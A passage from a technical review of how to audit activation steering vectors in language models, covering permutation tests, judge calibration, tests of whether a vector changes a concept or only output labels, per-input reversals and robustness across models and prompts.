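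Raj reports how often the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its comparison directions. From the results for each model, it did so 96% of the time for random directions of equal length, 84% for random directions of equal KL and 73% for sign-reversed directions. On Llama 3.1, the figure for sign-reversed directions was only 53%. With 20 draws per setting, the 97.5th percentile is close to the largest draw. If those draws were as similar to the real vector as SteerCheck's were, about one in 20 would have a cosine above 0.9 with it, and the real vector would often fail to beat that draw clearly.

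Raj matched the next-token KL divergence on 48 prompts taken from the other six behaviours, and got within 10% in about 95% of attempts (82% on Mistral). Raj did not match the sign-reversed vectors this way, so no comparison in the study combines equal KL with the same contrast pairs. Still, 28 pairings of model and behaviour provide far better evidence that the choice of direction usually matters than a single pairing does. SteerCheck gives a reason to doubt that only the chosen direction would have worked.

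### How many draws an audit needs

The p-value in such a test is the share of directions that do at least as well as the real vector, with the real vector itself included in the count. If $b$ of $B$ comparison directions do so, it is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{B + 1}.$$

*Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains why the p-value formula adds one to the numerator and denominator. Otherwise, a test in which no draw matched the real result would give a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws can justify. With Raj's 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Raj therefore treats the percentile results as descriptive, not as a significance test.

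Testing against several kinds of direction also makes it more likely that at least one comparison passes by chance. SteerCheck uses Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of three p-values by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. For the sycophancy vector, the random and subspace comparisons both had an unadjusted p-value of 1/321 (0.0031), which the correction raises to 0.0093. The sign-reversed comparison had a p-value of 5/321 (0.0156), which is unchanged.

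The correction determines the minimum number of draws. With B draws, the smallest possible adjusted value is 3/(B + 1), which occurs when no draw matches the real vector. SteerCheck requires a value strictly below 0.01, so it needs at least 300 draws, since 299 would give exactly 0.01. An early run with 100 draws could not have gone below 3/101, or about 0.030, however good the vector was. The audit used 320.

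The rule is stricter than necessary. If a vector must pass every comparison, the chance of a false overall pass is no higher than for a single comparison, even without the correction. The correction is therefore needed only for separate claims about each kind of direction. It did not change this verdict, because 0.0156 fails with or without it.

Each extra draw takes a lot of computation here because the model has to answer every question again for the new direction. Some other tests only reshuffle existing results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this 10,000 times by flipping the signs of measured differences, and treats the smallest possible p-value, about 0.0001, as the limit of the test's resolution.

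The meaning of a small p-value also depends on the comparison. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) distinguishes tests that draw from a known distribution from tests that rearrange the data. Comparing a steering vector with random directions is a test of the first kind, and its null hypothesis is that the steering vector is also a random direction. Hardly anyone would believe that of a vector fitted to data, so we learn little by rejecting it.

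Sign reversal tests whether swapping the two replies in a pair makes a difference. In the sycophancy data, the disagreeing reply always began with "No" and the agreeing one with "Yes", so a vector that merely promoted the word "No" could pass the test. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found that vectors that beat random directions in the original answer format lost this advantage when the answers were reversed.

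### Choices made before the results

A developer who tries ten layers and five doses will probably find a setting where the real vector beats its comparisons, even if only by luck. Testing that setting on new questions removes the luck, but the layer and dose were still chosen for the real vector and not for the comparison directions. Eftekharizadeh avoided this by choosing the layer where the hint was easiest to read from the activations, without looking at the effect of any intervention, and then analysed the final test data once. Luo and colleagues chose each layer for the positive controls by how well the contrast pairs agreed.

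*AROMA* (Zhang, 2026) steers a vision-language model's counting through four directions within one attention head. During development, a learned set of four directions reached 52.5% accuracy, while 20 random sets of four, fixed beforehand and applied with edits of the same size, averaged 27.2% and never exceeded 30.8%. Zhang then confirmed the method's gain over the unedited model on images generated after the method was final. Zhang calls a result "prospective" only if the method, comparison, outcome measure and statistical test were all fixed before the evaluation.

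Researchers can still run new analyses after fixing their choices. SteerCheck reports that its cosines came from an unplanned calculation and leaves the original verdict unchanged.

### What a failed test can mean

The sycophancy vector also failed SteerCheck's weak-tail test. The seventh smallest of its 128 effects was −1.5, so on seven questions the vector pushed the model the wrong way by at least that much. The adjusted p-values imply that 310 of the 320 random directions did at least as well on this measure. This is weaker evidence against the vector than it seems, because a direction that does almost nothing has effects near zero on every question, so its seventh smallest effect is well above −1.5. A strong vector with uneven effects fails the test even if its average effect depends entirely on its direction.

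Failing this test is not evidence that a vector doesn't work, because nobody had measured how often the test detects vectors that do. Luo and colleagues did measure this for the average effect. They calculated the direction in which the behaviour score rises fastest and mixed it with unrelated directions to get test vectors of known quality. With 100 draws per kind and a looser threshold, the audit reliably detected test vectors whose cosine with that direction was 0.20, but not those at 0.15. The sycophancy vector's cosine was 0.154, so this version of the audit would probably have missed a vector as good as that one, mainly because of the sign-reversed comparison.

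### Checking the judge against people

Scoring a choice between two answers requires only the model's probabilities, but free-form answers must be read, and hundreds of comparison directions produce too many for people to read. Luo and colleagues collected 246,528 labels from an automatic judge, Gemma-3-27B. To calibrate it, three people each rated the same 1,368 responses without knowing which condition had produced them, and they agreed unanimously on whether each response was factually correct.

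The judge agreed with them much less well, with a macro-F1 score of 0.562 against the minimum of 0.80 that the researchers had set in advance. The F1 score for each category is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's uses of the label that were right) and recall (the share of true cases that it found). Macro-F1 is the average of these scores, with each category weighted equally. The equal weights matter because 1,141 of the 1,368 responses were correct. A judge that called every response correct would be right 83% of the time, but its macro-F1 over the four categories (correct, false, mixed and unresolved) would be 0.23.

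The main results in both audits come from choices between two answers. The researchers based their conclusions about free-form answers on human ratings and used the judge's labels only to explore the data. The human ratings covered 600 responses from the comparison directions, too few to rank a steering vector against hundreds of alternatives. Raj used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge free-form answers without showing it the steering condition, but did not check its scores against people's judgments.

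## Whether the signal changes the named concept or only the output

A steering vector can outperform every comparison direction even if it only makes certain words more likely. In SteerCheck's sycophancy data, for example, every disagreeing reply opened with "No". When a user makes a false claim and asks "Am I right?", "No" is the honest answer, but it becomes the sycophantic one if the user asks "Am I wrong?" instead. A vector that only promotes "No" would therefore pass every test that uses the first wording and increase sycophancy with the second.

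### A "reasoning" vector that favours one label

Suppose a model has to answer "entailment" if a conclusion follows from a statement and "contradiction" if the two conflict, but it answers "entailment" every time. A developer collects a few contradictions that the model gets right with extra help, subtracts the average activation on its failures from the average on these successes, and calls the result a reasoning vector. The model answered "contradiction" in all the successes and "entailment" in all the failures, so the vector may contain little except the difference between the two words.

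In two dimensions, let the vector be (−1, 0). The margin is the logit for "entailment" minus the logit for "contradiction". Suppose the model's last step computes it as 3 × the first coordinate + the second. Each unit of dose then lowers the margin by 3 on every input. The developer could get the same result by subtracting 3 from the margin directly.

| Statement → conclusion | Correct label | Margin, unsteered | Margin, dose 1 | Margin, dose 2 |
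|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is a friend of Bob → Bob is a friend of Alice | Entailment | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| A is taller than B, B is taller than C → A is taller than C | Entailment | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| Alice is married to Bob → Alice is married to Alice | Contradiction | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| A is next to B, B is next to C → A is next to C | Contradiction | 1 | −2 | −5 |

The model answers "entailment" when the margin is positive. A developer who tests only the contradictions will see a dose of 2 raise accuracy from 0 to 100%, and will miss that the model now gets both entailments wrong. At a dose of 1, all four answers are right, but the vector hasn't added any reasoning, because the unsteered margins already ranked the items correctly and only the cut-off was wrong.

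### Cross-rule transfer

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) proposes an audit, called cross-rule transfer, to check whether a signal changes the named concept or only the output.

1. Find tasks with the same answer labels that the unsteered model gets right at least 95% of the time.
2. Apply the vector to all of these tasks, without a trigger.
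3. Count the correct answers that the model loses, and check how many of the errors are the label the vector was meant to produce.
4. If accuracy stays at 95% or more, classify the vector as a repair of the reasoning. If accuracy falls and that label dominates the errors, classify the vector as an output bias.

The tasks have to share their labels. An ordinary check for side effects might use trivia questions, where neither "entailment" nor "contradiction" is a possible answer, so a bias toward one of them would go unnoticed.

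Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had missed all 4,957 contradictions in a test set. Adding a vector at layer 13 of 16 corrected all of them without side effects, as long as a trigger switched the vector on only for the kinds of question the model had been failing. Random vectors of the same length left the answers unchanged, so the vector's direction mattered. Applying the vector to 500 entailment questions, however, reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model answered "contradiction" to 298 of them.

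Yuan and Vlachos also compared the vector with a direct bias, a constant added to the logits of the labels. The two had identical accuracy on three other reasoning tests. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because both had switched Llama from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction". Any two interventions that favour the same label strongly enough would produce the same match. A comparison at strengths that leave the answers mixed would be more informative.

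Steering at different token positions provides better evidence. The model writes its reasoning before the label. Steering only the label token corrected all the contradictions, while steering only the reasoning tokens corrected none. If the vector improved the reasoning, steering the reasoning tokens should have corrected some of the contradictions.

I think the audit's pass rule is too lenient. In the example, a dose of 1 keeps both entailments correct, so a constant bias would pass as a repair. The same may be true of the real vector at lower doses. According to the paper's text, no strength restored the contradictions without destroying the entailments, but its table lists 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1, both on the original benchmark and on a test of family relations. Accuracy collapses only at the chosen strength of 1.5. To pass, a vector should also have to beat the best-tuned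 output bias.

Failing the audit is ambiguous too, because a vector that set the concept "these statements conflict" would also make the model label entailments as contradictions if it were always on. The audit can therefore refute the claim that a vector repairs reasoning, but it can't show whether the vector changes the concept or only the output word without further tests, such as the one on token positions.

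A suspicious gain can also have a cause other than label bias. On a DeepSeek model, the vector raised accuracy on the family-relations test from 0% to 100%. The unsteered model had scored 0% because it gave no answers in a readable format. Yuan and Vlachos describe the gain as label injection, but always giving one label would score only 50% on that test, and the steered model gave both labels. It seems more likely that the vector got the model to state answers it could already work out.

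### Steering a task and then swapping the labels

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* examines vectors meant to make a model perform a task. Each prompt gave ten examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. A shuffled version paired the translations with the wrong words. The researchers identified the attention heads that did most to restore the right answer on shuffled prompts and averaged those heads' outputs over 45 correct prompts. They then added a multiple of this average at the last token of new shuffled prompts.

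They measured how much this raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to another answer from the same set. An effect of 1 equals the gain from copying the correct prompt's activation at that token into every remaining layer. Both answers were Spanish words, so a general push towards Spanish would mostly cancel out.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the translation vector had an effect of 0.824, while four comparison directions of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. On Qwen2.5-7B, the task was to put verbs into the past tense, and three comparison directions outperformed the intended vector. The strongest of the three was a vector for a different task, so the effect on Qwen's answers was not specific to the past tense. The two experiments used different tasks and layers, so they don't show that Llama is generally more selective than Qwen.

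The researchers then used two arbitrary labels as answers and let the prompt determine which one stood for the correct answer. They swapped the labels' meanings while keeping the task the same. Let $g_0$ be the vector's effect on the margin of label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and $g_1$ its effect on the same margin when label 1 is correct. The effect has two parts,

$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2},$$

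where $S$ follows the correct answer and $T$ stays with the literal label. A vector that favours the correct answer by 1 unit has $g_0 = 1$ and $g_1 = -1$, so $S$ is 1 and $T$ is 0. A vector that favours label 0 by 1 unit whatever it means has $g_0 = g_1 = 1$, so $S$ is 0 and $T$ is 1.

| Model | Follows the correct answer ($S$) | Stays with the literal label ($T$) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.315 | −1.094 |
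| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.250 | 0.225 |

Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93.3% of pairs and Llama on 70.3%. The effect of steering did not follow these labels. $S$ was negative in both models, so the part of the effect it measures pushed towards the wrong answer. $S$ was even more negative on pairs that the unsteered model solved under both assignments.

This rules out the explanation that the vector gives later layers an abstract "correct answer" signal, which they convert into whichever label the prompt requires. It doesn't mean the vector is a constant bias on output words. Such a bias would leave $S$ at zero, and boosting a fixed list of words could hardly favour the right translation over another Spanish word across 64 prompts. Adding the vector after the last layer, where it could only bias the output directly, had almost no effect in either model (−0.032 and 0.057).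 The researchers don't rely on that result, because a related numerical check fell outside its tolerance.

The vector might instead recreate the activation the model normally has when it performs the task. To test this, the researchers copied the correct prompt's activation into the shuffled run at the steering layer only. The effect was 0.014 in Qwen and −0.015 in Llama. The steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts at that point, and shrinking them to natural size removed nearly all of their effect. So the vectors did not work by restoring the model's usual activation there. But the experiment covers only the last token, and the model may represent the task at earlier tokens or across several layers.

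### Replacing a variable with its value from another input

Copying activations between runs is a much more precise test when the researcher has a hypothesis about what the network computes. In causal abstraction, a framework developed by Geiger et al., the researcher writes the hypothesis as a small program and assigns each of its variables to a part of the network. An interchange intervention then runs the network on a base input but replaces one part's value with its value on a source input, and the program predicts the resulting output.

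Suppose we hypothesize that a network adds three numbers by first computing $s = a + b$ and then $s + c$. The base input is 2, 3, 4, with the answer 9, and the source input is 5, 1, 7, with the answer 13. If a direction carries $s$, replacing its base value of 5 with the source value of 6 should change the output to 6 + 4 = 10. The output should instead be 13 if the direction only carries the final answer. Since 10 is not the answer to either input, a direction that only promotes one of those answers cannot pass the test.

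Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of input pairs on which the network's output matches the program's. The choice of program and inputs matters a lot. If a program's only variable is "the claim is false", and the program always answers "No" when that variable is true, a bias toward the word "No" can match its outputs perfectly.

The researcher also needs to find the direction. Distributed alignment search, another method from Geiger et al., starts with an arbitrary direction or group of directions and adjusts it until the swaps produce the outputs the program predicts.

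### The dormant-pathway objection

This search can find a direction that passes the test but the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this follows from the algebra. The swap replaces the base activation's component along a direction $v$ with the source activation's component along $v$.

Suppose the source activation is (4, 0) and the base activation is (0, 0). The output equals the second coordinate, which is 0 for both inputs, and later layers ignore the first. Now take $v$ = (0.707, 0.707), which mixes the two coordinates. Swapping the base's component along $v$, which is 0, for the source's, which is 2.83, produces (2, 2) and raises the output from 0 to 2. Copying the entire source activation would produce (4, 0) and leave the output at 0. The swap changes the output by activating a dormant pathway through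 the second coordinate, even though that coordinate does not distinguish the two inputs.

Makelov and colleagues found a case like this in a language model that had to choose which of two names completed a sentence. Distributed alignment search found a direction that seemed to encode the names' positions, but it was in a part of the network that earlier work had found contributed very little to the task. They found a similar illusion in factual recall. Both cases arose in multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer layer that expand the vector into many hidden units and then compress it. The compression ignores many directions, which creates many opportunities for illusions. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for the names' positions that held up in further experiments, and they consider the residual stream less prone to the problem.

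Tanyel and Ayvaz note in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) that Wu and others disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. Makelov and colleagues themselves describe another way to read the same algebra. Swapping along (0.707, 0.707) changes the output by +2, and swapping along (0.707, −0.707) changes it by −2. One could say that both directions carry the variable and normally cancel out, and that the swap separates them. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that networks contain so many perfectly cancelling pairs. Under either description, the developer has not found a direction whose value normally determines the output by itself.

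Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a check that avoids much of this dispute by comparing the effect of the learned direction with that of copying the whole activation at the same place. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as +2 and −2 add up to 0 in the example. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

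Learned directions often change a model's output more than replacing the entire input does. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one direction changed the judgment of a movie review three times as much. The usual training objective rewards larger effects, so the search favours directions that leave out whatever counteracts the effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to match the effect of replacing the entire input, the learned directions came close to that effect across 14 models. A developer who trains a steering vector for maximum effect should expect the same excess.

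### DISCOVER and edits to structured inputs

Another way to avoid rewarding large effects is to fit directions that describe the activations, and only afterwards test whether editing them changes the output. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, do this with a method called DISCOVER. It treats an activation as a sum of pairs, each of which combines an element with its position. Positions matter because adding up vectors for the words alone would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same activation. The formula is

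$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b,$$

where $f_i$ is the vector for an element, $r_i$ is the vector for its position, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. Training chooses the vectors, the matrix $W$ and the offset $b$ to bring $E$ as close as possible to the network's own activation.

In a simple case, the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the two positions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The pair CA becomes (3, 1). Subtracting (0, 1) for "A in second place" and adding (0, 2) for "B in second place" gives (3, 2), which represents CB.

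McCoy and colleagues applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b, an openly released OpenAI model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. When they replaced the activations for the varying part of each input with the formula's approximations, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. They then made 31 types of edit, which produced the intended output 90.3% of the time on average. For example, they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time, and edits that changed which function a piece of code called succeeded 95% of the time.

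A constant bias on the output can't explain these results, because the right answer also depends on the numbers or code that the edit doesn't change. The problem that Tanyel and Ayvaz identify is also much less of a concern, because the fitting never rewarded successful edits.

However, the edits changed every token and layer where the formula predicted a difference, which comes fairly close to rewriting the input. The inputs also followed templates, and the researchers specified the possible positions for each task by hand. DISCOVER is good evidence that people can edit variables such as "the second number" inside a large language model, but much weaker evidence that one vector at one layer could set something like sycophancy, which has no agreed elements or positions.

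### Checking that a later step uses the new value

Another experiment in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* gives the clearest case of a signal setting a variable. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a puzzle in which a series of moves changes a state, and had it write down the state after each move. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then changed this bit in the model's activation at the token where the model had just written it, without changing the text.

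Suppose the bit is 1 and the researchers change it to 0. The model should then write 1 if the next move flips the bit and 0 if the move leaves it alone. A signal that only promoted one answer would get one of the two cases wrong.

In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited bit 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for equally complex edits in random directions. Changing the next move changed the answer to match. When the researchers copied in activations from texts where the following state conflicted with the current move, the model followed the current move 80% and 90% of the time. A model trained on the same moves and final answers, but not on the intermediate states, stayed at chance. So the editable variable came from training the model to write down its states.

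A task vector of the kind used for translation also produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases on one version of the puzzle. But at most 13% of its squared length lay along the directions that carried the bit. Two signals can therefore have similar success rates while changing the activations very differently.

### Testing a sycophancy signal

I think a signal sets a concept if its effect varies with the rest of the input in a way that the concept predicts and an output bias would not produce. This should hold at a single signal strength, on inputs that weren't used to find the signal. Until the signal passes this test, a label such as "sycophancy" is only a hypothesis, like the label of an SAE feature.

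For the sycophancy signal, the developer could vary both the truth of the claim and the wording of the question. Three possible signals would then give different patterns of answers.

| Claim and question | Signal promotes "No" | Signal promotes disagreement | Signal removes the pressure to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, "Am I right?" | No | No | No |
| False, "Am I wrong?" | No | Yes | Yes |
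| True, "Am I right?" | No | No | Yes |
| True, "Am I wrong?" | No | Yes | No |

All three signals pass if the developer tests only false claims with "Am I right?". Buchan's vector also reduced agreement with true claims. This is evidence against it being the signal in the last column, which is the only one that satisfies the specification, but it doesn't show which of the other two it is.

Even the answers to these four questions would not justify the stronger claim that a vector makes the model treat a statement as false. The model would also have to use the new value in later steps, as it did in the puzzle. Suppose the developer steers a model until it denies that the Earth is round, then asks for the shortest flight from Tokyo to New York. If the model still plans a route over a sphere, the vector has changed its answer about the Earth's shape but not the information it uses for planning.

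## How consistently a signal works across inputs and models

A vector can outperform its comparison directions on average and still shift the model's output the wrong way on some inputs. In a hypothetical example with ten false claims, the margin for each claim is the model's logit for disagreeing minus its logit for agreeing, so the model disagrees when the margin is positive.

| Claim | Unsteered margin | Effect of steering | Steered margin |
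|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | +4 | −2 |
| 2 | −3 | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| 4 | −2 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| 6 | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| 7 | +2 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| 8 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 9 | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 | +1 | −2 | −1 |

The average effect is +1.1, and the model now disagrees with five claims instead of four. But steering made the model more inclined to agree with four of the ten claims, and on claims 8 and 10 it changed a correct disagreement into sycophancy. With a vector that added 1.1 to every margin, the average effect would be the same, but the model would get six claims right and no correct answer would become wrong.

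### The share of reversed inputs

An input is reversed if steering lowers its margin. The share of reversed inputs is

$$R = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } \Delta m_i < 0}{N},$$

where $\Delta m_i$ is the steered margin minus the unsteered margin on input $i$, and $N$ is the number of inputs. In the example, $R$ is 40%. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would reverse about half of the inputs, so a share near 50% is very bad.

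A specification needs a limit on $R$ because its other targets are averages. Suppose a model agrees with 40 of 100 false claims. Steering corrects 30 of these but makes the model agree with 10 claims it used to reject. Agreement falls from 40 claims to 20, which meets the target of halving it, but the users who made those 10 claims would have been better off without the signal. If all 10 are about medicine, the signal makes the model worse on a whole topic. The limit should therefore apply to each topic and wording separately.

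$R$ counts a fall of 0.01 the same as a fall of 5, and not every reversal changes the answer, as claims 7 and 9 show. A developer should also report how large the reversals are and how many correct answers the signal makes wrong.

### What the 2024 tests found

Tan, Chanin and colleagues describe *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) as the first work to analyse steering input by input. They made difference-in-means vectors for 40 datasets, mostly about a model's persona and attitudes, and tested them on two now-old models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each input, they measured the margin at seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. If the margin falls from 3 at a dose of −1 to 2 at 0 and 1 at +1, the slope is −1, and the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that input.

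Every behaviour had some inputs with negative slopes. On several datasets, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Where the typical slope was low, the inputs often fell into two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. In such a case, an average slope near zero may result from large effects in opposite directions that cancel out.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. The questions offered options A and B, which on some datasets stood for "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data by randomising which option showed the behaviour. This should have kept the vector from favouring either letter, but some behaviours were still easier to steer when the desired answer was A, and others when it was B. The format explained much of the variation between inputs on some datasets, but on others most of it remained unexplained.

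Changing the prompt disrupted steering less than one might expect. Tan and colleagues took a vector from plain prompts and applied it to prompts with an added instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. Behaviours that could be steered well on plain prompts mostly still could be, with a rank correlation of 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen, although steering was weaker on average. Vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, though the correlations between difference in behaviour and success of transfer were weak (−0.26 and −0.46). This is inconvenient for developers, who usually want a signal for situations in which the model behaves differently from normal.

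### Three methods on up to 36 models

Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that steered well on Llama also tended to steer well on Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They concluded that success depends mostly on the dataset, not the model. Two models are a small basis for that claim, and a much wider test of other methods found large differences between models.

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by favouring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. The original work reported results only on the first Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on ten models and kept the best settings for each. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy in choosing the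 single right answer rose on two models, stayed the same on five and fell on three. The likely reason is that the probabilities of right and wrong answers jump at the same layer, so comparing layers does little to separate them.

The other two methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A function vector combines the average outputs of selected attention heads, much like the translation vector described earlier. A task vector is the whole activation from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation on the new prompt. Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared each model's accuracy with each vector to its accuracy when given five examples. The table gives the share of model–task combinations that exceeded each level.

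| Method | Half of five-example accuracy | 75% of it | 90% of it | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, usual settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With the usual settings, function vectors failed to exceed half of the five-example accuracy in 53% of combinations. A full search over strengths and numbers of heads reduced this to 24%, while task vectors failed in 31%. These are favorable estimates because they use the best layer for each model and task.

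The best settings also varied a lot. On one Mistral model, the function vector for capital cities did nothing useful until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, although the method is based on the assumption that a handful of heads carry the information about the task. Da Silva and colleagues checked whether the number of layers, vocabulary size or other design differences explained the variation, and found no clear pattern. However, task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models they tried with at least 13 billion parameters.

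These accuracies are a good reason not to assume that a method that worked on two models will work on a new one. They are averages over test words, so they don't give the share of reversed inputs. They also don't directly contradict Tan's correlation, which concerns another kind of vector.

### Two predictors from the training pairs

Steering every model on every behaviour to find the failures takes a lot of work. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for warning signs in the activations already recorded to make the vector. They used 36 of these multiple-choice datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 250 pairs to make each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, and on between 3% and 50% of inputs in individual datasets.

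One predictor is the agreement among the training differences. For each pair, take the difference $d_i$ between the two activations and calculate its cosine with the steering vector $v$, then average:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{d_i \cdot v}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The pairs in the earlier example had differences of (5, 2) and (3, 4), which average to (4, 3). Their cosines with this average are 0.97 and 0.96, so $C$ is about 0.96. If the differences had been (5, 0) and (−3, 4), the average would have been (1, 2), and both cosines would have been 0.45. The average's length would have been 2.2, compared with 5 for each difference, because the differences partly cancel.

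Real data are closer to the second case. In Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector on the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long on the least steerable. If the differences were all the same length, $C$ would be one divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 on the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 on the least steerable.

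The other predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. Project every activation onto the line through the two group means and calculate

$$d' = \frac{\lvert \mu_+ - \mu_-\rvert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2\right)}},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the positive and negative examples, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. In the earlier example, the disagreeing replies lie at 6 and 7.4 and the agreeing ones at 0.8 and 2.6. The means are 6.7 and 1.7, the standard deviations 0.7 and 0.9, and $d'$ is 5/0.81, or about 6.2. With the same means and standard deviations of 5, $d'$ would be 1 and the groups would overlap heavily.

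Both predictors had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect and with the share of reversed inputs, but with 36 datasets a correlation of only about 0.33 would be significant. Depending on how Braun wrote the training prompts, steering reversed between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs on the six most steerable datasets, and around half on the six least steerable, so even the most steerable group would fail a specification that allowed reversals on 5% of inputs.

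### Whether one straight direction is enough

Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction doesn't capture some behaviours well. Adding a constant vector works if the same shift turns each undesired activation into its desired counterpart. Suppose three pairs of activations have differences of (4, 0), (4, 0) and (−2, 2). The average difference is (2, 0.67), and its dot product with the third difference is −2.67. If the model's answer on the third input depends on movement along that input's own difference, adding the average pushes the answer the wrong way.

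Two other findings support this view. Relative to their average, the lengths of the differences varied about as much on steerable datasets as on unsteerable ones, so a poor match between dose and input is probably not the main problem. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions and worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets.

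Low agreement can also have other causes. When the desired answer is A in half of the pairs and B in the rest, each difference contains the behaviour's direction plus or minus a direction for the letter. If the behaviour contributes 3 units and the letter 4, at right angles, every difference has a cosine of 0.6 with the behaviour's direction, even though that direction is the same in every pair. The letter contributions cancel in the average but still lower $C$. A dataset may also mix several behaviours, each with a single direction of its own.

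The experiment with training prompts raises a harder problem for $C$. Adding an instruction made the differences agree much more closely, to the point that ten pairs were enough for a stable vector on most datasets. Steering did not clearly improve. So $C$ helps to rank behaviours when the prompt format stays the same, but a developer can raise it by changing the format and gain nothing. (All the tests used one plain format, which may have favoured vectors from similar prompts.)

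Braun also separated the two groups with trained classifiers, which left little or no overlap even on datasets where steering worked badly. This is weak evidence that the activations contain information the average direction doesn't capture, because Braun fitted the classifiers and measured separation on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 coordinates. With more coordinates than activations, a linear classifier can usually separate even random labels perfectly.

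### One fixed dose under changed prompts

A developer who deploys a signal can't retune it for every conversation. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, March 2026), a benchmark, therefore uses calibration data to choose one dose per method and keeps it fixed. A method must then pass three gates: it must control the behaviour on ordinary prompts, preserve general ability, and keep its effect when the prompts change. The changes include role prompts, reworded templates, translation and Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

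Some methods failed even on the original prompts. On questions about hallucination, Llama-2-7B-Chat was right 58% of the time without steering. Contrastive activation addition raised this to 84% and inference-time intervention to 88%, but two methods based on PCA lowered it to 28%. On the 13-billion-parameter version, contrastive activation addition left accuracy unchanged at 58%. The accuracies move in steps of 2 points, which suggests about 50 questions per behaviour, so small differences may be noise.

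The next table gives the benchmark's main control score for contrastive activation addition on the same behaviour. Higher is better, and the maximum is 1.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, role prompt | Steered, reworded template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
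| Gemma-7B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, adding a role prompt removed more than half of the gain from steering. The role prompt could also lower an unsteered model's score, which may explain part of the drop. Qwen2.5-7B lost none of its gain, but that gain was small. For this method and behaviour, it seems that steering weakens by an amount that depends on the model. This seems to fit the results better than Ding and colleagues' description of steering in general as substantially brittle under mild changes.

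### Better data, better settings or non-linear methods

Defenders of steering can fairly blame some of these failures on crude settings. The full search raised the share of function vectors that exceeded 90% of five-example accuracy from 20% to 52%, and Davarmanesh and colleagues' scores rose sharply with a better recording token. But the search has to be repeated for each model and task, needs labelled test questions, and still left a quarter of the combinations below half.

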